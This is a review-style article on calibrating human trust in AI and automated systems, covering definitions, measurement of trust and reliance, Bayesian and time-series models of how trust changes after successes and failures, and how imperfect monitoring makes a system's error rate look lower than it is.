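# Calibrating trust in AI and automated systems: observed performance, relational signals and repair after failure

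## What trust, reliance and calibration mean and how they are measured

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Without it, people accept bad work because they trust the system too much or reject good work because they trust it too little. Engineers and psychologists began studying the subject in the 1980s, when computers started advising industrial plant operators and sometimes taking over from them. Researchers now study the same problem in self-driving cars, chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

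A man photographs a mole on his forearm, and a phone app labels it harmless. He had half decided to see a doctor, and now he has to choose between doing so and relying on the app. He cannot check the app's answer himself, and he is the one who falls ill if it is wrong. He is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that delegates a task to a system and bears the result.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give one of the most cited definitions of trust in an automated system. They define it as the attitude that the system will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. For example, a man who stays at home on an app's advice is relying on the app. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the app that would justify his trust, such as competence and honesty.

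Lee and See separated trust, as an attitude, from behaviour by using a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. A researcher who defines trust as the action will mistake other influences for trust, such as a heavy workload or an operator's confidence in her own skill. Another much-cited definition, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995 for trust within organisations, places trust at the intention stage, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party.

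In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's estimate of the actual trustworthiness based on the available cues. Two people can reach different estimates for the same system if one relies on experience with it and the other on a certification label.

People often rely on systems they do not trust. A nurse with an hour to finish forty records may accept every summary a program writes while thinking poorly of the program. Schlicker and colleagues warn that time pressure and social conformity can produce behaviour that looks like trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that many developers use AI coding assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. They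 therefore object to studies that measure trust by the share of code suggestions developers accept. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. High stakes can have the same effect. For example, a lawyer who trusts a translation program may still translate the decisive clause of a contract herself.

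Some philosophers, as Everett and colleagues report, argue that a person can rely on an AI system, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires a trustee who can act from good will or answer to a commitment. Participants in one study, however, found it natural to say that they trusted an AI and unnatural to say that they trusted the moon. Even if the philosophers are right, people hold something like trust towards these systems, and it affects what they do.

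### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability with three terms. The definitions are easiest to see if trust takes the form of an expected success rate, so that trust and capability share a scale. (Real trust seldom comes in that form.)

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Say the app classifies 70 of every 100 moles correctly. A user who expects 70 correct answers has calibrated trust. One who expects 90 overtrusts the app, and one who expects 50 undertrusts it.

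Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose three apps are right 60, 75 and 90 times in 100, and a user expects 73, 75 and 77. His average expectation is correct, but his expectations span only 4 points while the apps' accuracy spans 30, so he will treat the worst app and the best one almost alike.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or time instead of the whole system. An app that checks photographs of moles might be right 96% of the time on sharp, well-lit photographs and 60% of the time on dim ones. A user who expects 78% on both has low functional specificity, but would still look perfectly calibrated on an even mix of photographs. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust tracks changes in performance over time. If a faulty update cuts the app's success rate from 90% to 50% for one day in twenty, the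 long-run average falls only to 88%, and someone whose trust follows that average will trust the app far too much on the day of the fault. The app's overall record is therefore of little use to a man checking a mole, who needs to know how accurate the app is today on photographs like his.

Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced in 1997. Lee and See define misuse as relying on automation where its assumptions fail, and disuse as rejecting capabilities it has. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Trust only tends to affect reliance in these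 ways, because workload, stakes and habit also influence whether people use automation.

### The bases of trust and the two channels

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three qualities that people look for in someone they might trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. Lee and See adapted these qualities to automation as performance (what the automation does), purpose (why its designers made it) and process (how it works).

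| In a person (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | In automation (Lee and See) | What the man with the app might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | The app was right about 91 of 100 moles that a laboratory later examined |
| Integrity | Process | The app compares border, colour and size, and its maker publishes its errors |
| Benevolence | Purpose | A hospital commissioned the app to find cancers early |

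The translation is inexact in places. Integrity concerns a colleague's principles, while process mostly concerns whether a machine's algorithm suits the situation. Purpose also has a purely practical side, because a tool works best on the job it was designed for.

People also infer one basis of trust from another. Lee and See note that someone who watches a system perform draws conclusions about how it works, and then about what its designer intended. People also reason in the other direction, from a known intention to expected performance. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and is fragile when it has only one. In research on human relationships, trust that came from understanding the other person's motives was less fragile than trust that came from reliable performance alone.

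These bases suggest that a principal can come to trust a system through two channels. The informational channel carries evidence about how well the system performs and where it fails, such as outcomes, a stated accuracy, a confidence score or a list of known limits. The relational channel carries signals about the system's or its maker's intentions, candour and regard for the principal, such as warmth, apologies, promises and admissions of fault. Ability and performance fall mostly under the informational channel, benevolence and purpose mostly under the relational one, and integrity and process under both. For example, if the app's maker explains how the app arrives at its labels, the man learns something about where the app will fail, and he also learns something about the maker from its willingness to explain. This distinction leaves open whether relational signals are also evidence of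 capability.

"Informational" and "relational" are descriptive labels for a distinction that researchers draw under several names. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) separates functionality trust from human-like trust, and *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) separates instrumental from relational trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses cognitive and emotional trust, a pair that goes back to Daniel McAllister's 1995 work on human relationships. These pairs overlap but don't match exactly. McAllister's pair distinguishes trust based on reasons from trust based on feeling, so moral trust can be cognitive when someone has good reasons to believe that a company is honest.

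### Questionnaires and repeated ratings

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) examined 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured what people said about their trust, about 26% measured behaviour, and about 20% measured both. The rest were theoretical and had no user study of this kind.

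A trust questionnaire can be as short as three statements. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares aids for judging whether AI answers are true, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they could trust the tool, whether they were confident in it, and whether it was reliable. The first statement expresses an attitude, while the last expresses a belief about the system. Everett and colleagues find this mixture of attitudes and beliefs throughout the field.

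Longer scales can combine the two channels in one score. The Trust in Automation Scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, adds items on the system's reliability to items on its integrity. A better record and a more sincere manner could therefore raise the score by the same amount, and readers could not tell from the total which was responsible. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that side with the user, instead used a scale with separate parts for moral trust and performance trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that many scales distinguish performance, process and purpose, but few authors analyse them separately. Two papers that did so found that the same treatment affected the parts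 differently.

Trust changes from trial to trial, and a single questionnaire at the end of a study can't show those changes. About a third of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured trust only once. Researchers can instead ask for a quick rating after each trial. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that does this for conversations with a chatbot. It logs the participant's ratings at each step alongside what the chatbot did, and participants also complete questionnaires before and after the session. But frequent ratings have to be short, often a single question, and Wischnewski and colleagues consider improvised one-item measures less reliable than validated scales.

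### Measuring reliance: a worked example

Behavioural studies usually follow the judge-advisor design, in which a participant gives an answer, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. Switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the system's. Weight of advice, which is used for numerical estimates, is how far people move towards the system's answer, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. If a participant first guesses 100, the system suggests 140 and the final guess is 130, the weight of advice is 0.75.

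Both measures record how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. To judge that, the researcher has to know whether the person or the system was right. For example, a participant might judge 100 photographs of moles. Her first answer agrees with the system's on 60 of them, and she keeps it; on the other 40, they disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which gives formulas for the standard measures, excludes the 60 agreements because agreement from the start does not clearly show reliance.

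| First answers | Cases | She switches to the system's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, the system is right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| She is right, the system is wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Her appropriate AI reliance is the share of the 30 cases in which she accepts a correction, 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. Her appropriate self-reliance is the share of the 10 cases in which she holds firm against bad advice, 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. (The literature calls these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, or RAIR and RSR.)

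The main weakness in her judgement is that her decisions to switch depend little on whether the system is right. She switches in 70% of the cases where it is right and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. The cruder measures don't show this. Her final answer matches the system's in 87 of 100 cases, which could be mistaken for strong trust, and her switch fraction is 27 ÷ 40, or about 0.68.

The two reliance scores should be reported alongside accuracy and how much harm errors would do. The participant is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements. If she had accepted the system's answer every time, she would have been right in 30, with an appropriate AI reliance of 1 and an appropriate self-reliance of 0. Someone who cares only about the number of right answers should prefer blind acceptance to her judgement. Someone for whom the ten bad recommendations would be disastrous should prefer neither.

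In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference chance could easily explain. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how far people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score does not show that people had learned to tell the two apart.

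### Setting trust against capability

Measuring calibration requires comparing a person's trust in a system with the system's capability, but the usual measures of trust do not allow this comparison. Some studies ask for trust as a number. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), for instance, asked participants to rate an adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 on such a scale does not show that a person's trust is calibrated to a system that is right 80% of the time. Reliability is the frequency of success on tasks of a stated kind, whereas the rating has no unit, may reflect honesty and goodwill as well as competence, and depends on how each person uses the scale. If two people both rate this system 80, but one expects 95 right answers in 100 and the other expects 65, the first overtrusts it and the second undertrusts it.

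People's estimates of how often a system will be right can be compared directly with its accuracy, because both use the same unit. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users and an AI system for detecting skin cancer, collected such estimates alongside trust questionnaires and compared both with the system's measured performance. These estimates cover only the part of trust that concerns beliefs about performance.

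The most common method among the 96 studies surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues was to compare people's trust ratings of a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and to call trust calibrated if the more reliable system scored higher. This shows that people notice a difference, but it can't show overtrust or undertrust, because people may overrate or underrate both systems and still rank them correctly. Other studies measured the correlation between trust and capability, which the survey prefers, but this can also mislead. If a person expects 40, 55 and 70 right answers from three systems that give 60, 75 and 90, the correlation is perfect even though the person underestimates every system by 20 answers.

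The third method compares behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid, with credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to calculate how many images it made sense to hand over, then count anything above that number as overtrust and anything below it as undertrust. This method comes closest to identifying miscalibrated trust, but a participant who hands over too many images may only want less work. It also suits tasks where people can accept or reject each output. Wischnewski and colleagues observe that when a system acts largely on its own, researchers can see little more than whether and when people take back control. Their survey also found no field studies among the 96 it covered, so its evidence comes from laboratories and online panels.

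More recent studies increasingly measure behaviour, but they don't share a single method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on whether the final answer follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Another ten used the pair of scores from the worked example, and two assessed whether the technology's influence had improved or worsened the decision. These methods can give different results when, for example, a person and a system both begin with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it. The traditional view counts this as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing, whereas the pair of scores excludes the case.

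Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Newer data from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) fit that conclusion. Participants' reports of how far they relied on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. This correlation is high enough to make questionnaires worth using, but far too low for them to replace measures of behaviour. It also concerns following advice of any quality, which is easier to predict than following the right advice.

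How to measure a system's capability is also unsettled. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found that researchers have yet to integrate their various ways of measuring whether a system deserves trust. Of the 22 behavioural studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novice participants and seven used a simulated system. Twenty had participants answer before they saw any advice. The reliance scores require this step, but people who delegate a whole task never take it. Most of the studies also scored each decision separately, so they provide little evidence on how reliance develops as a person gains experience with a system.

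## How trust rises and falls with observed successes and failures

Much of what researchers know about changes in trust goes back to a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial on a different day. Participants had no explanation for the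 faults and could judge the plant only by how it performed.

Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when one failed. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a time-series model, which predicts each trust rating from the previous rating and from recent events. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted the model for fighter cockpits in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation:

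trust now = 0.570 × last trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

Performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. Fault size runs from 1, for a pump that misses its setting by about 15%, to 4, for one that misses by about 35%. If performance stays at 80% and no pump fails, trust settles at 9.1 out of 10. A fault of the largest size lowers it to 6.2 at once. If the pump works again on the next trial, trust returns to 8.6 and then climbs slowly. If the fault continues, trust sinks towards 5.0. (These figures hold performance fixed. A real fault would also reduce the plant's output, and trust would fall further.)

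More than half of any departure in trust from its usual level carries over to the next trial, so the effects of a fault spread over several trials. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding events from two or three trials back did not improve the model's fit. Those events still affect the prediction through the last trust rating, though their influence fades quickly, so the result does not mean that operators forgot them.

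Operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on more than their trust in them. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the simulated plant. In the second, operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control, and their individual biases for or against automation together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence explain less by themselves, because these percentages include the biases. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

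People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, a rule of thumb that Yang and colleagues draw from this research and that later work supports. An operator may therefore switch to manual control because her own skill has improved, even if her opinion of the automation hasn't changed. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators also checked automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust affected how much evidence they gathered as well as which controllers they used.

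### How far one result should move trust

A sharp fall after a single failure can look like an overreaction. To tell whether it is one, researchers need to know how far a reasonable person would have moved. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

expected success rate = (S × p₀ + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

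Here p₀ is the success rate a person expects at the start, and S is the weight of that expectation, measured as a number of observed results. A large S means the person holds the expectation firmly.

Suppose an accountant uses a program to classify invoices and checks every classification. She expects it to be right 70% of the time (p₀ = 0.7), and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten results (S = 10). If the program gets the first invoice right, her expectation should rise to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.727; if not, it should fall to 7 ÷ 11, or 0.636.

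She gives both results equal weight, but the failure lowers her estimate by 6.4 percentage points and the success raises it by only 2.7, because she expected a success. If the program really is right 70% of the time, a 70% chance of rising 2.7 points exactly offsets a 30% chance of falling 6.4.

Trust that falls more after a failure than it rises after a success is therefore not in itself a sign of bias when the person expected success. Someone who expects a system to succeed 90% of the time should lower their trust nine times as much after a failure as they raise it after a success. Someone who expects success only 30% of the time should adjust their trust more after a success. Trust in a mostly successful system can stay level only if the falls are larger than the rises, because the rises happen more often.

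A sharp fall in trust after a failure does not establish that people give failures too much weight, because people who have seen almost nothing but success should lose a lot of trust when a failure occurs. Researchers often cite two studies as evidence of this bias. Lee and Moray's operators saw the pumps work for many trials before the first fault, and participants in a later study by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues saw one or two failures among about 20 successes. Trust fell sharply in both studies. To establish a bias, researchers need evidence that people weigh a failure more heavily than a success after allowing for what they expected.

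### Separate weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model in which the two weights can differ. It keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience and β for bad, and works as follows:

1. At the start, each person has some amount of α and β, which represent expectations brought to the task. Predicted trust is α ÷ (α + β), a number between 0 and 1.
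2. After each success, α grows by a fixed weight, ws.
3. After each failure, β grows by a different fixed weight, wf.
4. Predicted trust is then α ÷ (α + β) with the new totals.

In the model, trust follows a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1, and predicted trust is the distribution's mean. If both weights are 1 and the totals begin at 7 and 3, the model is the same as the accountant's formula.

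Guo and Yang illustrate unequal weights by adding 20 to the success total for each success and 50 to the failure total for each failure. If the totals begin at 140 and 60, trust starts at 0.70. One success raises it to 0.727, as in the accountant example. One failure lowers it to 0.56, whereas equal weights of 20 would have lowered it only to 0.636.

The weights also determine where trust ends up. Call the system's reliability r. After a large number of tasks, n, it has succeeded about r × n times and failed about (1 − r) × n times. The starting totals are by then too small to matter and n cancels out, so trust settles at:

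r·ws ÷ (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

With a weight of 20 for each success and 50 for each failure, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 18 ÷ 23, or about 0.78. For a system that is right 70% of the time, it settles at 14 ÷ 29, or about 0.48. Trust stays below the system's accuracy even with more experience, because each new failure gets the same extra weight as the old ones.

A person with these weights would still tell the two systems apart. Her trust in them differs by 30 points and their reliability by 20, so she has good resolution but poor calibration, assuming a trust rating of 0.78 means she expects success 78% of the time. If the rating also reflects how much she dislikes errors, she may be judging the system's reliability correctly.

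Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. Participants steered with a joystick while the drones' detection system warned them of threats in photographs. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The model's predictions of reported trust had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model.

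Guo and Yang attribute the better fit partly to the accumulating weight of past experience, which means a failure moves trust a lot at first and less later on. In Lee and Moray's equation, a given fault always has the same immediate effect. But the model had considerable help in the test, because it started with each person's trust ratings from ten training trials and received a new one every ten trials. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also altered the two rival models so that all three used only the drones' performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original versions would have done with information about what the participants did.

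It is unclear from the estimated weights whether people are biased against failures. In Guo and Yang's data, failures generally had more weight than successes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a similar experiment with 130 people and a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Across all participants, the average weight was 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure. But in the largest group, which had 91 people, successes had slightly more weight than failures (2.21 against 1.88).

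Even in that group, at its average starting totals, a failure on the first trial would lower trust by 0.33 points out of 100, while a success would raise it by only 0.22. As in the accountant example, this is because the participants started with fairly high expectations.

The starting totals in this group were also large. After 100 trials with a detector that was right 66% of the time, those totals would still make up over 60% of the combined total. People like these would need far more than 100 trials to approach the long-run level, so their initial beliefs would shape their trust throughout the experiment.

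### Three types of person

Averages also hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that changed roughly as the model predicted and became steadier with experience. "Oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. Chung and Yang found the same three types, with 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

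"Bayesian" here means that the Beta model fits the person well, but someone who weights successes and failures unequally can fit it perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Oscillators are mainly people whose ratings the model fails to predict, which could include both people who reacted strongly to each result and people who moved the rating slider carelessly.

The disbelievers are easier to interpret because they also behaved differently. In Chung and Yang's experiment, they checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They did not detect threats significantly better and they steered worse, so they averaged 963 points out of 1,500, while the Bayesian decision makers averaged 1,082. They were also more confident in their own performance, which fits Lee's finding that self-confidence matters alongside trust.

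Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's type from seven characteristics, such as neuroticism and the expectation that automation will be nearly perfect. Their method was right for 70% of people whose data had not been used to build it. But 91 of the 130 participants (70%) belonged to the largest group, so assigning everyone to that group would have been right about as often. The method may still help to find some disbelievers and oscillators, but an organisation could not rely on it to decide who needs closer supervision or extra training.

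### When the same error costs more trust

The models described so far treat every failure alike. Yang and colleagues tested whether people do too. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen earlier. On each trial they gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale later converted to 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

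| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust about three times as far as successes. In the two comparisons that held the person's answers constant, the ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. The Bayesian formula gives the same ratios for someone who expects the aid to be right 72% to 76% of the time. As the aid was in fact right 70% to 90% of the time, this asymmetry alone is no evidence that participants gave failures too much weight. (The comparison is rough, since participants rated their trust and not their expected success rate.)

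The effect of the final outcome is harder to justify. When participants began with the right answer and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A principal who judges this way will forgive errors that happen to do no harm, but the next error of the same kind may be harmful.

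However, the experiment does not fully isolate outcome bias. Participants who began with the right answer could end up wrong only by switching to the aid's answer. Those who switched may have expected more of the aid on that trial, so its error would have surprised them more, and even an unbiased person's trust falls further after a bigger surprise. They may also have resented being misled. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning good and bad outcomes after people decide whether to follow the advice.

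There was no comparable effect for correct advice. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants took the advice and succeeded, and by 1.6 points when they ignored it and failed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The change in trust also depended on participants' own first answers. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first been wrong, but by 1.2 when the participant had already been right. Yang and colleagues count this difference as a bias too, because the aid was equally correct both times. That seems too harsh, since an aid that is right where its user is wrong is more useful than one that repeats what the user already knows. If trust means an attitude that the system will help achieve a goal, some extra trust may be reasonable. It would be a mistake only if trust means an estimate of how often the aid is right.

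By the end, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aid was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so these small adjustments added up to higher trust in more reliable aids. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of each adjustment, which suggests that the groups' final trust differed mainly because they had seen different numbers of failures.

### Belief reports that do not move

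An average change of one or two points could mean that everyone moves a little, or that most people don't move and a few move a lot. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 240 participants and 7,200 trials, and found many cases in which participants didn't change their estimate of the AI's future accuracy. Participants worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. These estimates are expected success rates, so the Bayesian formula applies to them more directly than to trust ratings.

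To apply the formula, the researchers had to estimate S, which measures how firmly each person held the starting belief. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer, and calculated S from the replies. When the replies did not make sense, the researchers generally set S to 10.

People did not change their reported belief after 67.3% of trials. The researchers calculated a slope relating the changes in people's reports to the changes the formula called for. A slope of 1 would mean that reports moved as far as the formula called for on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that they did not respond. The slope was 0.494 across all the reports in this analysis and 0.949 among those that had moved.

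The second slope, 0.949, does not measure how quickly people learn, because it covers only reports that researchers selected for having moved. Biswas and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from it that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. Suppose the formula gives a rise of 4 points after each of five successes. A user's private belief rises by only 2 points each time, and he doesn't touch the slider until his belief has shifted by 10. He reports no change for four trials, then a rise of 10 on the fifth. Over all five trials, his reports moved half as far as the formula, but on the fifth trial alone, they moved two and a half times as far. He learned slowly throughout, but selecting only the trial where he moved the slider makes him look fast.

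The unchanged reports are ambiguous too. Some participants may have ignored the evidence, while others may have rounded their answers, tired of the question or changed their minds too little to report it. Those who never changed their reports in all 30 trials still had something to learn, since the feedback differed from their beliefs by about as much as it did for everyone else. Their reports stayed about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the other participants started at a similar distance and reduced it to 21 points.

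The researchers also compared 18 models of how reports change. In the main comparison, a "no change" model best described 35.5% of the ten-trial sequences. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news came second with 26.1%, and the plain Bayesian formula best described only 0.9%. But ten trials are too few to classify people with confidence. When the researchers simulated data from the model with separate learning rates, their method correctly identified it only 40% of the time.

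### First impressions, longer use and mental load

Early results might matter more than later ones for two reasons. The first is that people know less at the start, so each result changes their expectations more. The accountant's first observed failure lowers her expectation by 6.4 points, but after 40 more invoices, with 70% of them right, another failure would lower it by only 1.3 points. In the Bayesian formula, the order of results still makes no difference to the final belief. The second possible reason is that first impressions last, so someone who sees three failures followed by seven successes would end up trusting the system less than someone who sees the same results in reverse.

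There is little evidence for the second kind of effect. Biswas and colleagues found that about 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% later, but growing knowledge or fatigue could explain the difference. When they compared all 18 models, a model with a special jump after the first trial best described only 4.7% of sequences. There is clearer evidence that what people bring to the task affects their trust. In the picture experiment, participants with a greater general tendency to trust machines still trusted the aid more after 40 trials, after controlling for its reliability.

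There is little evidence on longer use. In Guo and Yang's data, most people's trust varied at first and then steadied. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the skin-cancer study, found that trust fell over 15 cases, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the experimental condition. The drone experiment took about an hour, the picture experiment took about half an hour, and even Lee and Moray's operators worked for only three days, so these studies cannot show whether trust settles, drifts or turns into habit over months of daily use.

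Mental load may change how people learn from results as well as how much they rely on a system. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) examined whether load changes only some of the ways people update trust, and its subtitle reports evidence that it does. If so, weights measured in one setting may not apply in another. Participants in the drone experiments did two tasks at once, so the results may not apply to someone who reviews a system's work at leisure.

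### Where the models disagree

The models differ most in how long past results affect trust. The effect fades within a few trials in Lee and Moray's equation but never fades in the Bayesian formula or the Beta model. Suppose the accountant's program is right on 90 of the first 100 invoices, and a faulty update then cuts its success rate to 50%. If it gets five of the next ten invoices right, the Bayesian formula still gives an expected success rate of 85%. By then, a person whose memory faded as fast as the operators' would have noticed almost the whole drop. The Bayesian formula works well only while the system's reliability stays constant, an assumption Guo and Yang also list among their model's limitations.

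Most existing data cannot show which kind of memory people have because, as *Trust Calibration in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* points out, most studies of changing trust used systems of constant reliability. Dekarske and colleagues come closer to a test. They had 80 people search a screen alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. For one group the agents' capability changed from trial to trial, and for the other it stayed the same for 21 trials at a time. A time-series model performed better in the group with frequent changes, and the researchers suggest that recent results may have had extra influence. A more decisive experiment would change one system's reliability partway through without telling participants, and measure how many trials their trust took to adjust.

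Operators' experience may also affect how much of a system's history they consider. Raeth and Reising point out that the operators in the original experiments were inexperienced. They assumed that experienced pilots would draw on a longer history, but tested this only in computer simulations. Comparing experts and novices on the same sequence of failures would test this assumption in people.

Settling the dispute over failures requires data from systems that people expect to fail more often than not. If someone expects success 40% of the time and S is again 10, then with equal weights a success should raise her expectation by 5.5 points and a failure should lower it by 3.6. If a failure has two and a half times the weight of a success, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, it should lower her expectation by 8 points, more than a success raises it. The two accounts predict opposite patterns in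 this case, but both usually predict larger falls than rises for systems like those in the drone and picture experiments, which were right 62% to 90% of the time.

Researchers would also need to ask for expected success rates and trust ratings separately. Participants in Guo and Yang's data rated their trust and estimated the drones' reliability after every trial, but Guo and Yang fitted their model to the trust ratings. Comparing the two would show whether people misjudge how often a system fails, or judge it correctly and trust it less anyway. Biswas and colleagues suggest investigating unchanged reports by varying the incentives and how researchers ask the question. If people changed their reports more often when accuracy was rewarded, some who seemed not to learn would turn out to have learned without reporting it.

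All these tests depend on participants finding out promptly whether each result was right, which many principals never do.

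## What monitoring shows the principal and what it misses

A principal learns from the failures she notices, which may be only a fraction of those that occur. Suppose the accountant's program misclassifies 10% of invoices and her quick checks catch 30% of its errors. Out of 1,000 invoices, 100 are wrong and she finds 30, so the program appears to have an error rate of 3%. As she checks more invoices, her estimate of the program's success rate will move towards 97% and she will become more confident in it, although the true rate is 90%.

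If she knew her checks caught 30% of errors, she could divide 3% by 0.3 to get the true error rate. To estimate the share she catches, she could ask a colleague to slip 50 misclassified invoices into the pile and count how many she finds. But this only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the program's own. If the colleague leaves out tax codes while the program tends to pick plausible but wrong categories, she'll overestimate how many of the program's errors she catches.

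Changes in her checking can also look like changes in the program. If she becomes more careful and catches 60% of errors, the apparent error rate doubles to 6%. If she gets busy and catches only 15%, it falls to 1.5%.

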